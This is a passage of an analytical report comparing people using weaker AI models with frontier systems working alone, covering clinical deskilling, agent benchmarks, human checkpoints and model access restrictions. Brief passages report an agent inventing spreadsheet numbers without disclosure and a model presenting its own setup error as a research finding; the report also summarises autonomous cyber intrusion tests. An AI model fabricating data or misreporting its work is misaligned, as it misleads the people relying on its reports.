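The software is certified for clinical use, but the trial used standardised cases, according to its registry entry, Veeva's *evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*. The trial therefore provides no evidence about patients. It also can't test for synergy, because it has two groups of doctors and no score for the software alone.

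### Whether doctors lose the skill to correct

All of this assumes that the person's ability stays the same. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible decline at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and they used it on some days but not others.

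The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average.

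This observational study compared different patients at different times, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. The true increase was probably larger, because the study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

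The number per patient of advanced adenomas, which are the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, suggest doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for proper trials.

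A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
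|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant improvement was among inexperienced doctors while they were using AI. They may have kept part of that improvement, but they were also gaining experience throughout the trial, and they saw different patients in the last phase.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors also doesn't rule out a fall of up to about 5 points, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

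If the Polish effect is real, it matters most for the teams in this report, because the doctors who are supposed to correct the tool are the ones who use it regularly. In the earlier example, a doctor and a model were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, so the doctor could correct the model in at most 16% of cases. If the doctor's accuracy falls by 6 points and the loss is spread evenly, that maximum drops only to 14.8%. But if doctors stop looking carefully at whatever the tool doesn't mark, the loss will fall mainly on cases the tool misses, and in the worst case the maximum drops to 10%. Even a perfect adjudicator could then no longer close the 11-point gap in the radiology example.

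Skill loss can also make a tool look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues note that in randomised trials, the doctors working without AI may have become worse at working unaided because they use AI on other patients. Comparing them with doctors using AI would then overstate how much the tool improves on doctors' performance before it arrived.

Some lost skills may not matter. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. The technology improved until they rarely needed to. The same may happen with diagnosis, but that would be because AI could diagnose well without a doctor's help. A hospital that relies on staff to make up for a weaker model still needs them to have the skill.

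Penda's data are more encouraging. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, and stayed roughly level among those who couldn't. Clinicians who saw the warnings seem to have learned to avoid what triggered them. It is unclear whether they became better at medicine or only at writing notes that didn't trigger warnings, because nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

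### The missing autonomous arm

Field studies can measure what happens to patients, how much work a tool saves and whether people keep using it properly after the first month, which written cases can't. But they almost never include an AI system that works alone. One exception in Sánchez's review is a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. This is a narrow task that uses a standard photograph, whereas a system treating Penda's patients would need somebody to examine them first.

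Giving patients treatment that no clinician has approved would be hard to justify just to fill in a missing study arm. Penda's silent mode offers a safer way to get part of the answer. For clinicians without the tool, the model read the notes and recorded responses that nobody saw. A clinic could run a frontier system in the same way, ask it for a complete plan at each visit, and have independent doctors grade that plan alongside the one from the clinician and the weaker model. This would compare the plans directly on the clinic's own patients, though the system would still depend on the clinician's examination, and the grades wouldn't show how patients would have fared under its plans.

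## Tests of AI agents with and without human guidance

Penda's tool comments on one patient visit at a time. An AI *agent* carries out a longer job and chooses each step itself, such as finding data, writing code, running it and reporting the results. Besides correcting the final answer, a person working with an agent can set the direction, catch a mistake before later work depends on it, or refuse to accept the result.

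### What a single check can do

Suppose a job has $n$ steps, an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability $p^n$. An agent with a 97% chance of getting each step right would complete about 54% of 20-step jobs correctly.

A person's check helps most at a step where the agent often fails. In the invented example below, the first step is to choose an approach. A weaker model chooses well 70% of the time and gets each later step right 98% of the time. The frontier system's figures are 90% and 99%. A person checks only the weaker model's choice of approach, corrects 80% of the bad choices and leaves all the good ones unchanged. This raises the weaker model's success rate at that step from 70% to 94%.

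| Jobs finished correctly | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 65% | 48% | 26% |
| Weaker model, first step checked | 87% | 64% | 35% |
| Frontier system alone | 86% | 74% | 55% |

The single check makes up for the weaker model's disadvantage in a five-step job but falls far short in a 50-step job, because the person improves one step while the frontier system is better at all 50. The person also has to pick the right step, because checking a routine one would raise the weaker model's score on the 20-step job by less than one point.

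Real agents repair some of their own mistakes, so their success probably falls more slowly than this. But they also build on the mistakes they miss. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher checking the first few outputs would probably have caught the problem within minutes.

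More checks would help more, but they take time, and people who have to approve every step may stop reading what they approve.

### Tests with models from 2024 and 2025

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. (This is not the Brodeur who tested o1-preview on the doctors' cases.) Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight. They tried to reproduce published results from leading social science journals, find coding errors and propose further checks. The human-only teams reproduced 94% of the results, the AI-assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%.

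The assisted teams resemble Doctor C in the first section. They did far better than the AI-led teams, but only because their members could already do the job. ChatGPT gave them no measurable advantage, and the teams without it found significantly more major coding errors.

The 37% figure is out of date because it comes from the 2024 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4-generation models far weaker than the systems of late 2026. Brodeur and colleagues consider it a likely lower bound on what AI could do even in 2024.

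Agents had improved by October 2025 but were still well behind people on a range of office work. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford hired 48 workers and assigned three to each of 16 tasks, such as analysing attendance data or designing a logo. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

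The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the workers', but the agents took 88% less time on tasks that both completed. The two OpenHands set-ups cost $0.94 and $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for a worker. At those prices, a client could pay for several attempts and an hour of a person's time to check them, provided the checker can tell good work from bad. Bad work isn't always easy to spot. One agent couldn't read the scanned bills it had to enter in a spreadsheet, so it made up plausible numbers without saying so.

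The workers could use any tools, and about a quarter of their workflows included AI. Those who used AI for a single step worked 24% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over the whole task were 18% slower, largely because they had to check and debug its output. Workers chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the less expert ones were more likely to hand over everything, so the slowdown may partly reflect their lower expertise.

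Wang and colleagues also tested one way of having a person and an agent work together. They chose a data analysis job that Manus had failed because it got stuck navigating the folders. This time a person collected the files, and Manus then finished the job correctly, 68.7% faster than the person working alone. This shows that a person can help a lot by doing one well-chosen step, but because the job was picked for the agent's failure, the figure is weak evidence about the average job.

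Upwork, the marketplace where Wang and colleagues found their workers, reported in its own 2025 study that feedback from expert freelancers raised agents' completion rates by up to 70%. That figure is the most favourable case, and Upwork has a commercial interest in the result because it earns money when clients hire freelancers. Feedback also gives the agent another attempt, so measuring what the expert adds requires a comparison in which the agent tries again without feedback.

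### A person who can stop the work

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human checkpoints in June 2026 on a system of agents that conducts social science from question to draft paper. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't the company's strongest model at the time. In the supervised version, a person had to approve three things:

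1. The research question, before seeing any results.
2. The strategy for separating cause from correlation, before seeing the final estimates.
3. The decision to publish.

Three experts graded the output without knowing which version had produced it. They found a critical failure, such as an impossible question or an invented reference, in 72 of 100 unsupervised runs and 16 of 100 supervised ones.

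The checkpoints deserve only part of the credit. The supervised version also used fixed, tested code to prepare the data and calculate the estimates, while the unsupervised agents wrote their own. A smaller experiment separated the two changes, with 20 runs in each cell:

| Share of runs with a critical failure | No human checkpoints | Human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write their own code | 70% | 45% |
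| Fixed code | 35% | 20% |

The checkpoints made a difference of five runs in the first row and three in the second. Either difference could be due to chance, though both are in the same direction. Fixed code, which needs no human attention once written, seems to have helped at least as much.

The count also favours supervision because Zhu and colleagues recorded a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study. In the main experiment, 35% of supervised runs lacked a credible causal strategy but only 16% counted as failures, so in at least 19 runs a person presumably stopped the work. Under this rule, someone who refused to publish anything would have had no failures despite producing no papers.

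Stopping bad work is still useful. In one run, the agents compared rural people with city dwellers to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme, but the data showed that their trends already differed before it began. The AI reviewers at first played down the problem and suggested repairs, but the person at the last checkpoint rejected the study.

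The person had more influence in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, February 2026), which also compared two ways of using that influence. In its experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of three fashion products in a computer game. Each period, they or a language model decided how much to order. The model was apparently Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's lighter models. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no stock left over.

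| Who decides the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Model that sees the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person who sees the advice of both | 0.534 |

For each product, Baek and colleagues took the better of the second and third rows, which averages 0.484. The team in the last row beat that by about 10%. This is synergy, although the "person alone" in this comparison had the formula's help. The result is less consistent for individuals, since the average participant clearly beat the better of their own likely score and the model's on only one of the three products.

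Orders for one product show how a person can stop an error from accumulating. Some never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way and so ordered too little. The model sometimes followed the formula, but many participants realised that the goods were lost and ordered more. This resembles Meehl's broken-leg case, except that failing to notice the lost goods would have distorted every later order too.

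Occasional guidance didn't help the model, which did slightly worse with it than without it, though the difference is small enough to be noise. Participants could send advice only every four periods, which might be too late to prevent damage, and the model then had to turn their advice into orders. Baek and colleagues expect that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could change this result.

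Baek and colleagues didn't test a stronger model, which would have had to score more than 0.534 on the same three products to beat the team. People improved on the tested model mostly by noticing seasons, lost orders and shifts in demand, and a stronger model might notice those too.

### Instructions written in advance

People can also give their guidance before the agent starts. For *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts built 60 research projects from 11 fields of science and wrote several versions of the instructions for each. The fullest version gives the equations, the procedure and the parameter settings. Another gives only the type of method, and a third gives only the goal and the data. The scoring is the same for every version.

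| Model (August 2026) | Full method | Type of method only | No method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort | 71.78 | 49.57 | 51.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 (one run) | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.05 | 35.45 | 33.09 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 55.79 | 35.24 | 27.78 |
| Average of all 18 set-ups | 50.91 | 29.10 | 26.62 |

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison on long tasks. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 18.5 points when neither had a method. With the full method, GLM-5.3 gained 30 points and scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol did without one, so human guidance more than made up for the gap between the models. Nine of the 17 other set-ups also did better with the full method than GPT-5.6 Sol did without it, though one led by only a quarter of a point.

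However, the guidance had to be complete to help much. Telling the agents only the type of method raised their average score by just 2.5 points, and they processed 59% more text than when given the full method. Turning a method into a working procedure was evidently harder for them than choosing one. A manager who tells an agent to "use a regression" may therefore add very little.

The people who wrote the full instructions already had a reference solution, so they had in effect done the thinking for the agent. A scientist facing a new problem can't give such instructions, but a laboratory repeating an established protocol can, and a weaker model with the protocol could well beat a stronger one without it. If the laboratory could use the stronger model, though, it would give that model the protocol too. With full instructions for both, GPT-5.6 Sol led GLM-5.3 by 8.7 points. Good instructions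 roughly halved the loss from having only the weaker model.

ASI-Bench measures guidance, not oversight, because nobody watched the agents work. Written instructions take effort to write once and can be reused for many runs, but their author isn't there to respond when something unexpected happens. A live supervisor can respond, if the agent gets the relevant facts from them.

Weaker models may be worse at getting information from the people they work with. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 200 tasks, 40 of them from ASI-Bench, into conversations between an agent and a researcher who holds information the agent needs. In the tasks that tracked specific missing facts, Claude Opus 5.5 obtained 99% of them, GPT-5 mini 68% and GPT-5 nano 63%. If the same happened with real people, weaker models would miss part of what those people know. But language models played the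 researchers, and each model talked to a copy of itself, so the weaker models may have scored lower because they played the researcher badly. Scores also didn't always rise with model strength, since the older and lighter Gemini 3 Flash obtained slightly more of the facts than GPT-6 Astra did at low effort.

### Where the strongest agents still fall short

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers in the summer of 2026. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

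The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People only fixed a software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started from sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, and abandoned them after small, weak tests. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts and raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents added caveats when they should have started again. The agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, repeated nearly all these failures on one of the questions.

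The study had no arm in which a researcher read the plan on the second day and sent the agent back to its first idea, so it is unknown whether that would have saved either paper. The study also covered only two papers, and the graders had already answered the questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers.

Agents also seem to be weak at choosing research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent produced five complete papers without any research input from people, and AI reviewers rated their novelty low. During development, the kind of research the agent produced changed with the one or two sentences that set the area, so even brief human direction can matter a great deal at the start.

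More recently, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. None of the models Hong tested in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. In the October round, Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 included too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. Such output can still be useful, but a person has to find and fix each mistake. An Epoch employee meets the standard by definition, so an employee using nearly any model would presumably produce better work than any of these models alone, though more slowly.

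Experts also did much better than AI models in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a test of business decisions in Europe. Their answers passed 92.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. That gap overstates the experts' advantage. They answered only 33 of the 413 questions, and they had written the questions and the marking checklists themselves. They had also rewritten each question, about 30 times on average, until an AI model did badly on it. All the paper's authors work for an AI company, Sovrano AI.

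### Where systems working alone have pulled ahead

The evidence favoring autonomous systems is at least as strong, and much of it comes from mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. Within a day the proof had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

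Mathematicians had worked on that conjecture for 35 years without proving it, and had earlier AI models to help in the last few. This isn't a controlled comparison, because nobody recorded how much effort people put into the problem with those models. But it is the clearest example in this section of a frontier system doing alone what people with weaker tools had failed to do.

Agents have also overtaken people in some engineering tasks. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using a weak model to train a stronger one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In medicine, o1-preview alone scored more than twice as high on the treatment cases as doctors using GPT-4 had.

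In most of these examples, apart from medicine, a computer can tell whether the work succeeded, and that removes much of the need for human judgement. Suppose a system solves a problem in a share $p$ of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and a checker recognises every correct answer, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A system that finds a valid proof once in ten attempts has a 96% chance of finding at least one in 30 attempts. The failed attempts use computing power, but nobody has to read them because the checker rejects them. Without the checker, a mathematician would have to read up to 30 long arguments, most of them wrong in ways that are hard to see.

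Cheap checking helps weaker models as well. One that succeeds once in 50 attempts needs about 150 to reach 95%. So a weaker model can sometimes catch up with a stronger one through extra computing and no human help, unless the problem is beyond it and $p$ is zero. People still have to decide which theorem is worth proving and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. (A break-in on a test network is just as easy to confirm, which matters for the cyber tests in the next section.)

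Checking the work took a lot of expert time in the studies where agents did badly. The EuroExec experts needed about five hours to grade six answers to one question, and Kirgis and colleagues had to recruit people who had spent months on the same problem. If AI reviewers became reliable enough to replace such graders, open-ended research would become much more like mathematics, where results are easier to check. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected both bad papers, but the study had no good paper for comparison, so they may reject everything.

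Agents are also improving at work that people have to judge. The Remote Labor Index asks human evaluators whether an agent's work on a paid freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 now meets it on 15.8%. Some of that rise comes from better software around the model. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Mollick gave Fable 5.2 one loose instruction to make something impressive and judged the resulting video about as good as a human expert's, though this is one person's view of one result.

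### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies compares a live person using a weaker model with a stronger model working alone on the same long tasks. ASI-Bench tests a weaker and a stronger model without a live person, and the inventory study and the checkpoint study include a live person but no stronger model.

A study could combine them by running the five arms from the first section on unpublished projects like those in ASI-Bench. The people should be qualified in the field but should not have written the projects or seen the solutions. A sixth arm should let the weaker model work alone with as many attempts and as much computing as the team used. Otherwise, the benefit of a second try could be mistaken for the benefit of human judgement. Graders shouldn't know which arm produced the work. If a person rejects a result and nothing replaces it, the project should count as unfinished.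 The researchers should separately count the serious errors that reach a final product, and record all the time that people spend.

If about half the projects succeed, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in success rate between two arms takes roughly 390 attempts in each, or fewer if every arm does the same projects. With two hours of supervision per attempt, the two team arms would need about 1,600 hours of expert time. That is a lot for an experiment, but contributors to Zhou and colleagues' ASI-Bench spent more than 31,000 hours building and checking it. The person-alone arm would take much more expert time per project, so it could use a smaller random sample of the projects.

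Half of the projects should have results that a computer can check, and half should need expert graders. A person with a weaker model probably has little chance of beating a late-2026 system on the computer-checked projects. The outcome on the expert-graded projects is much harder to predict.

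## What the evidence implies for restricting access to the strongest models

Restricting access to a strong AI model is usually meant to stop people from using it to do harm, but it also means that people who would have used it for ordinary work, such as reading scans or repairing software, must use something weaker. If people working with weaker models can match the strongest systems, the restriction does little harm to ordinary users but also does little to stop misuse.

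### Restrictions in force in late 2026

The tightest restriction is to keep a model inside the company that built it, as developers do for a while with every new model. GPT-6.2 Astra was still restricted in this way when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested it between 10 and 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI released the model later that month.

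Developers release some other models only to organisations they have vetted. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. About 50 organisations had access at first, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, all of which had to meet security requirements. The current version, Mythos 5.2, is open to security teams and life scientists verified through one of two programmes.

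According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Most people without access to Mythos therefore lose very little. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The restriction mainly affects people who do security work or sensitive biology and haven't passed the vetting.

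OpenAI has split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. According to the commentator Goryachev, the public version refuses advanced offensive work but still helps people review and repair code. A programme called Daybreak gradually loosens the limits for vetted defenders.

Governments can override a developer's choices about access. In June 2026 the Trump administration shut down access to Mythos 5, then let Anthropic restore it for a limited group of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview.

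The US government also restricts access to computing power. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule limits which models a company can train and run, unlike the vetting programmes, which control who can use a finished model.

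Finally, some users restrict themselves, like the hospitals that keep patient data on their own servers. By default, Anthropic stores what people send to Mythos models for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. Even a hospital that passes the vetting could therefore find that its own rules forbid using the model on patient records.

### What excluded users lose

Even when people working with a weaker model fix enough errors, net of those they introduce, to match a stronger one, whether an organisation can rely on them often depends on how long the corrections take.

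Suppose an organisation sorts incoming cases, such as scans or insurance claims, and can't use a frontier system. The figures below are assumptions, though the two accuracy figures are close to those for the radiology cases in the first section.

- The weaker model is right in 81% of cases and the frontier system in 92%, so the gap is 11 points.
- A reviewer spends six minutes on a case. Reviewers correct 70% of the weaker model's errors and spoil 2% of its right answers.
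- Five reviewers each do this for six hours a day, so together they can check 300 cases.
- The 30% of cases where the model is least confident contain 70% of its errors, spread evenly among them. Reviewers check those cases first.

When the reviewers check everything, net correction is 11.7 points (70% of 19 minus 2% of 81), and the team narrowly beats the frontier system. An 11.7-point correction is a generous assumption, since the largest in the seven clinical studies was 10.4 points.

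| Cases per day | Share that five reviewers can check | Team's accuracy | Frontier system alone | Reviewers needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 92.7% | 92% | 2 |
| 300 | 100% | 92.7% | 92% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 90.0% | 92% | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 81.9% | 92% | 138 |

When an organisation handles 1,000 cases a day, five reviewers can close most of the gap between a weaker model and an autonomous frontier system by checking the least certain cases first. At 10,000 cases a day, five reviewers barely affect the result, and the organisation would need 138 to match the frontier system.

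The size of the gap matters even more than these figures suggest. If the frontier system were only 5 points better than the weaker model, 28 reviewers would be enough to close the gap on 10,000 cases. Halving the gap cuts the staff needed by about four-fifths, because reviewers start with the cases most likely to be wrong. To close the last few points, they have to read thousands of cases in which the model is usually right.

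An organisation with access to the frontier system could have its reviewers check that system's answers too. If they caught the same share of its errors, they would raise its accuracy to 95.8% at 300 cases a day. The restriction would then lower the organisation's accuracy by about 3 percentage points at that volume, but by about 10 at 10,000 cases a day. In ChatBench, the equivalent loss was 5 to 9 points.

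Six minutes is also optimistic for a lot of work. When AISI used AI to look for security flaws in its own software, analysing the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise. Many of the flaws were less serious than the model's ratings indicated, or impossible to exploit in practice. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered, so this method took the most human time, even though it was easy to set up.

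Small organisations with skilled staff and a modest number of checkable cases lose least from a restriction. Organisations with many cases, or with no one qualified to check the answers, lose much more. People working on problems that only the strongest models can solve may lose the whole benefit of those models, because weaker models don't give them a nearly right answer to correct.

### The dispute over small models and Mythos

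Restricting access to a model limits misuse only if people without it can't do similar harm by other means. The debate has centred on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested whether small, cheap models could recognise some of the same flaws. Its author, Fort, works for AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He picked out the code that contained the flaws and showed it to eight models. All eight recognised the flaw that Anthropic had publicised most. They included gpt-oss-20b, the model from the first section that runs on a single graphics card. Only one model fully worked out a subtler flaw.

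After Fort published these results, Chase Brower pointed out that gpt-oss-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the code. Fort then gave six models both versions, three times each. All 18 answers about the flawed code were correct, but 12 of the 18 about the repaired code were wrong. Three models, including gpt-oss-20b, reported a flaw in both versions every time. For those three, the original result is almost no evidence of skill, since a program that always answered "flawed" would have scored just as well. The larger gpt-oss-120b, also open-weight, got all six right.

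*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models had detailed context about where to look and what to look for. Fort accepts that they had help with where to look. He writes that his tests show only that much of the reasoning is widely available once somebody has isolated the right code, not that open models can find and exploit such flaws from start to finish.

Isolating a software flaw may be most of the work. The consultancy Booz Allen tested nine frontier models on a planted flaw, and all did very well. But all nine scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

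Fort answers that cheap models can scan everything, inside software that chooses targets and filters the results. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a later test of such a pipeline on both flawed and repaired code, in which some small open-weight models did surprisingly well. Filtering matters a great deal. If a scanner wrongly flagged two-thirds of 10,000 sound pieces of code, as the six models did with the repaired one, someone would have nearly 6,700 false alarms to check, which would take about 670 hours at six minutes each. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because repaired code looks a lot like the flawed original.

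AISLE's record shows that a skilled team can find important flaws without relying on Mythos. Axios reports the company found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, which is very widely used software. Fort says AISLE used a range of models, and that Anthropic's weren't consistently the best for its purposes. But nobody has given such a team and Mythos the same unexamined code and compared what each found.

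The restricted model may have a clearer advantage in exploiting flaws than in finding them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that Fort's tests and another replication both leave open whether Mythos is better at turning flaws into working attacks. I think restricting Mythos does little to stop experts from finding flaws, but may do more to slow people who don't have the expertise that weaker models lack.

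### What novices add to a model

Studies of novices give a better idea of what those people can do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult questions about biology that could be misused. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, far more time than in most experiments.

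Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, so accuracy rose by a somewhat smaller factor. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

On most sets, however, the best model did better without the novice:

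| Questions | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25% | 49% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42% | 61% (best model) |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% (best model) |

The last row looks like an exception, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. The result may have a simpler explanation, because some participants found questions from that exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early for that reason. Only ten people did the written questions, so a few such cases could matter.

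Novices with AI therefore depended heavily on the model's knowledge. Where they add nothing to that knowledge, as on the first two sets, restricting them to weaker models should lower their performance by roughly the difference between the models' scores.

Security exercises give a similar result. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for AISI with 157 people. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had none. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills, but the gains were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

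*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on the same challenges. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. People using the chatbots of August 2025 had struggled with the challenges for up to eight hours. The researchers gave the agent no useful security advice and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

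This comes close to a direct comparison, and the newer system did much better. But the agent could run commands and see the results, while the earlier participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice on the computer themselves, so some of the improvement may come from the software around the model. Both Claude models were publicly available, so restricting Mythos Preview did nothing to limit attacks at this level.

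Physical work is different because a language model can't do it alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong (not the Hong who tested models at Epoch AI), Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out procedures related to making viruses. A randomly chosen half could use leading models with some of their safety filters off. Of that half, 5.2% completed the central procedures, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

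So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from a decrease of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. For mid-2025 models, lack of manual skill was evidently a bigger obstacle than lack of access to AI, and restricting the models would have had little effect on who succeeded.

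### A test that only the newest models passed

A change of model can also turn certain failure into reliable success. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Each model had to break in without human help. Constantin gives these results:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
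|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

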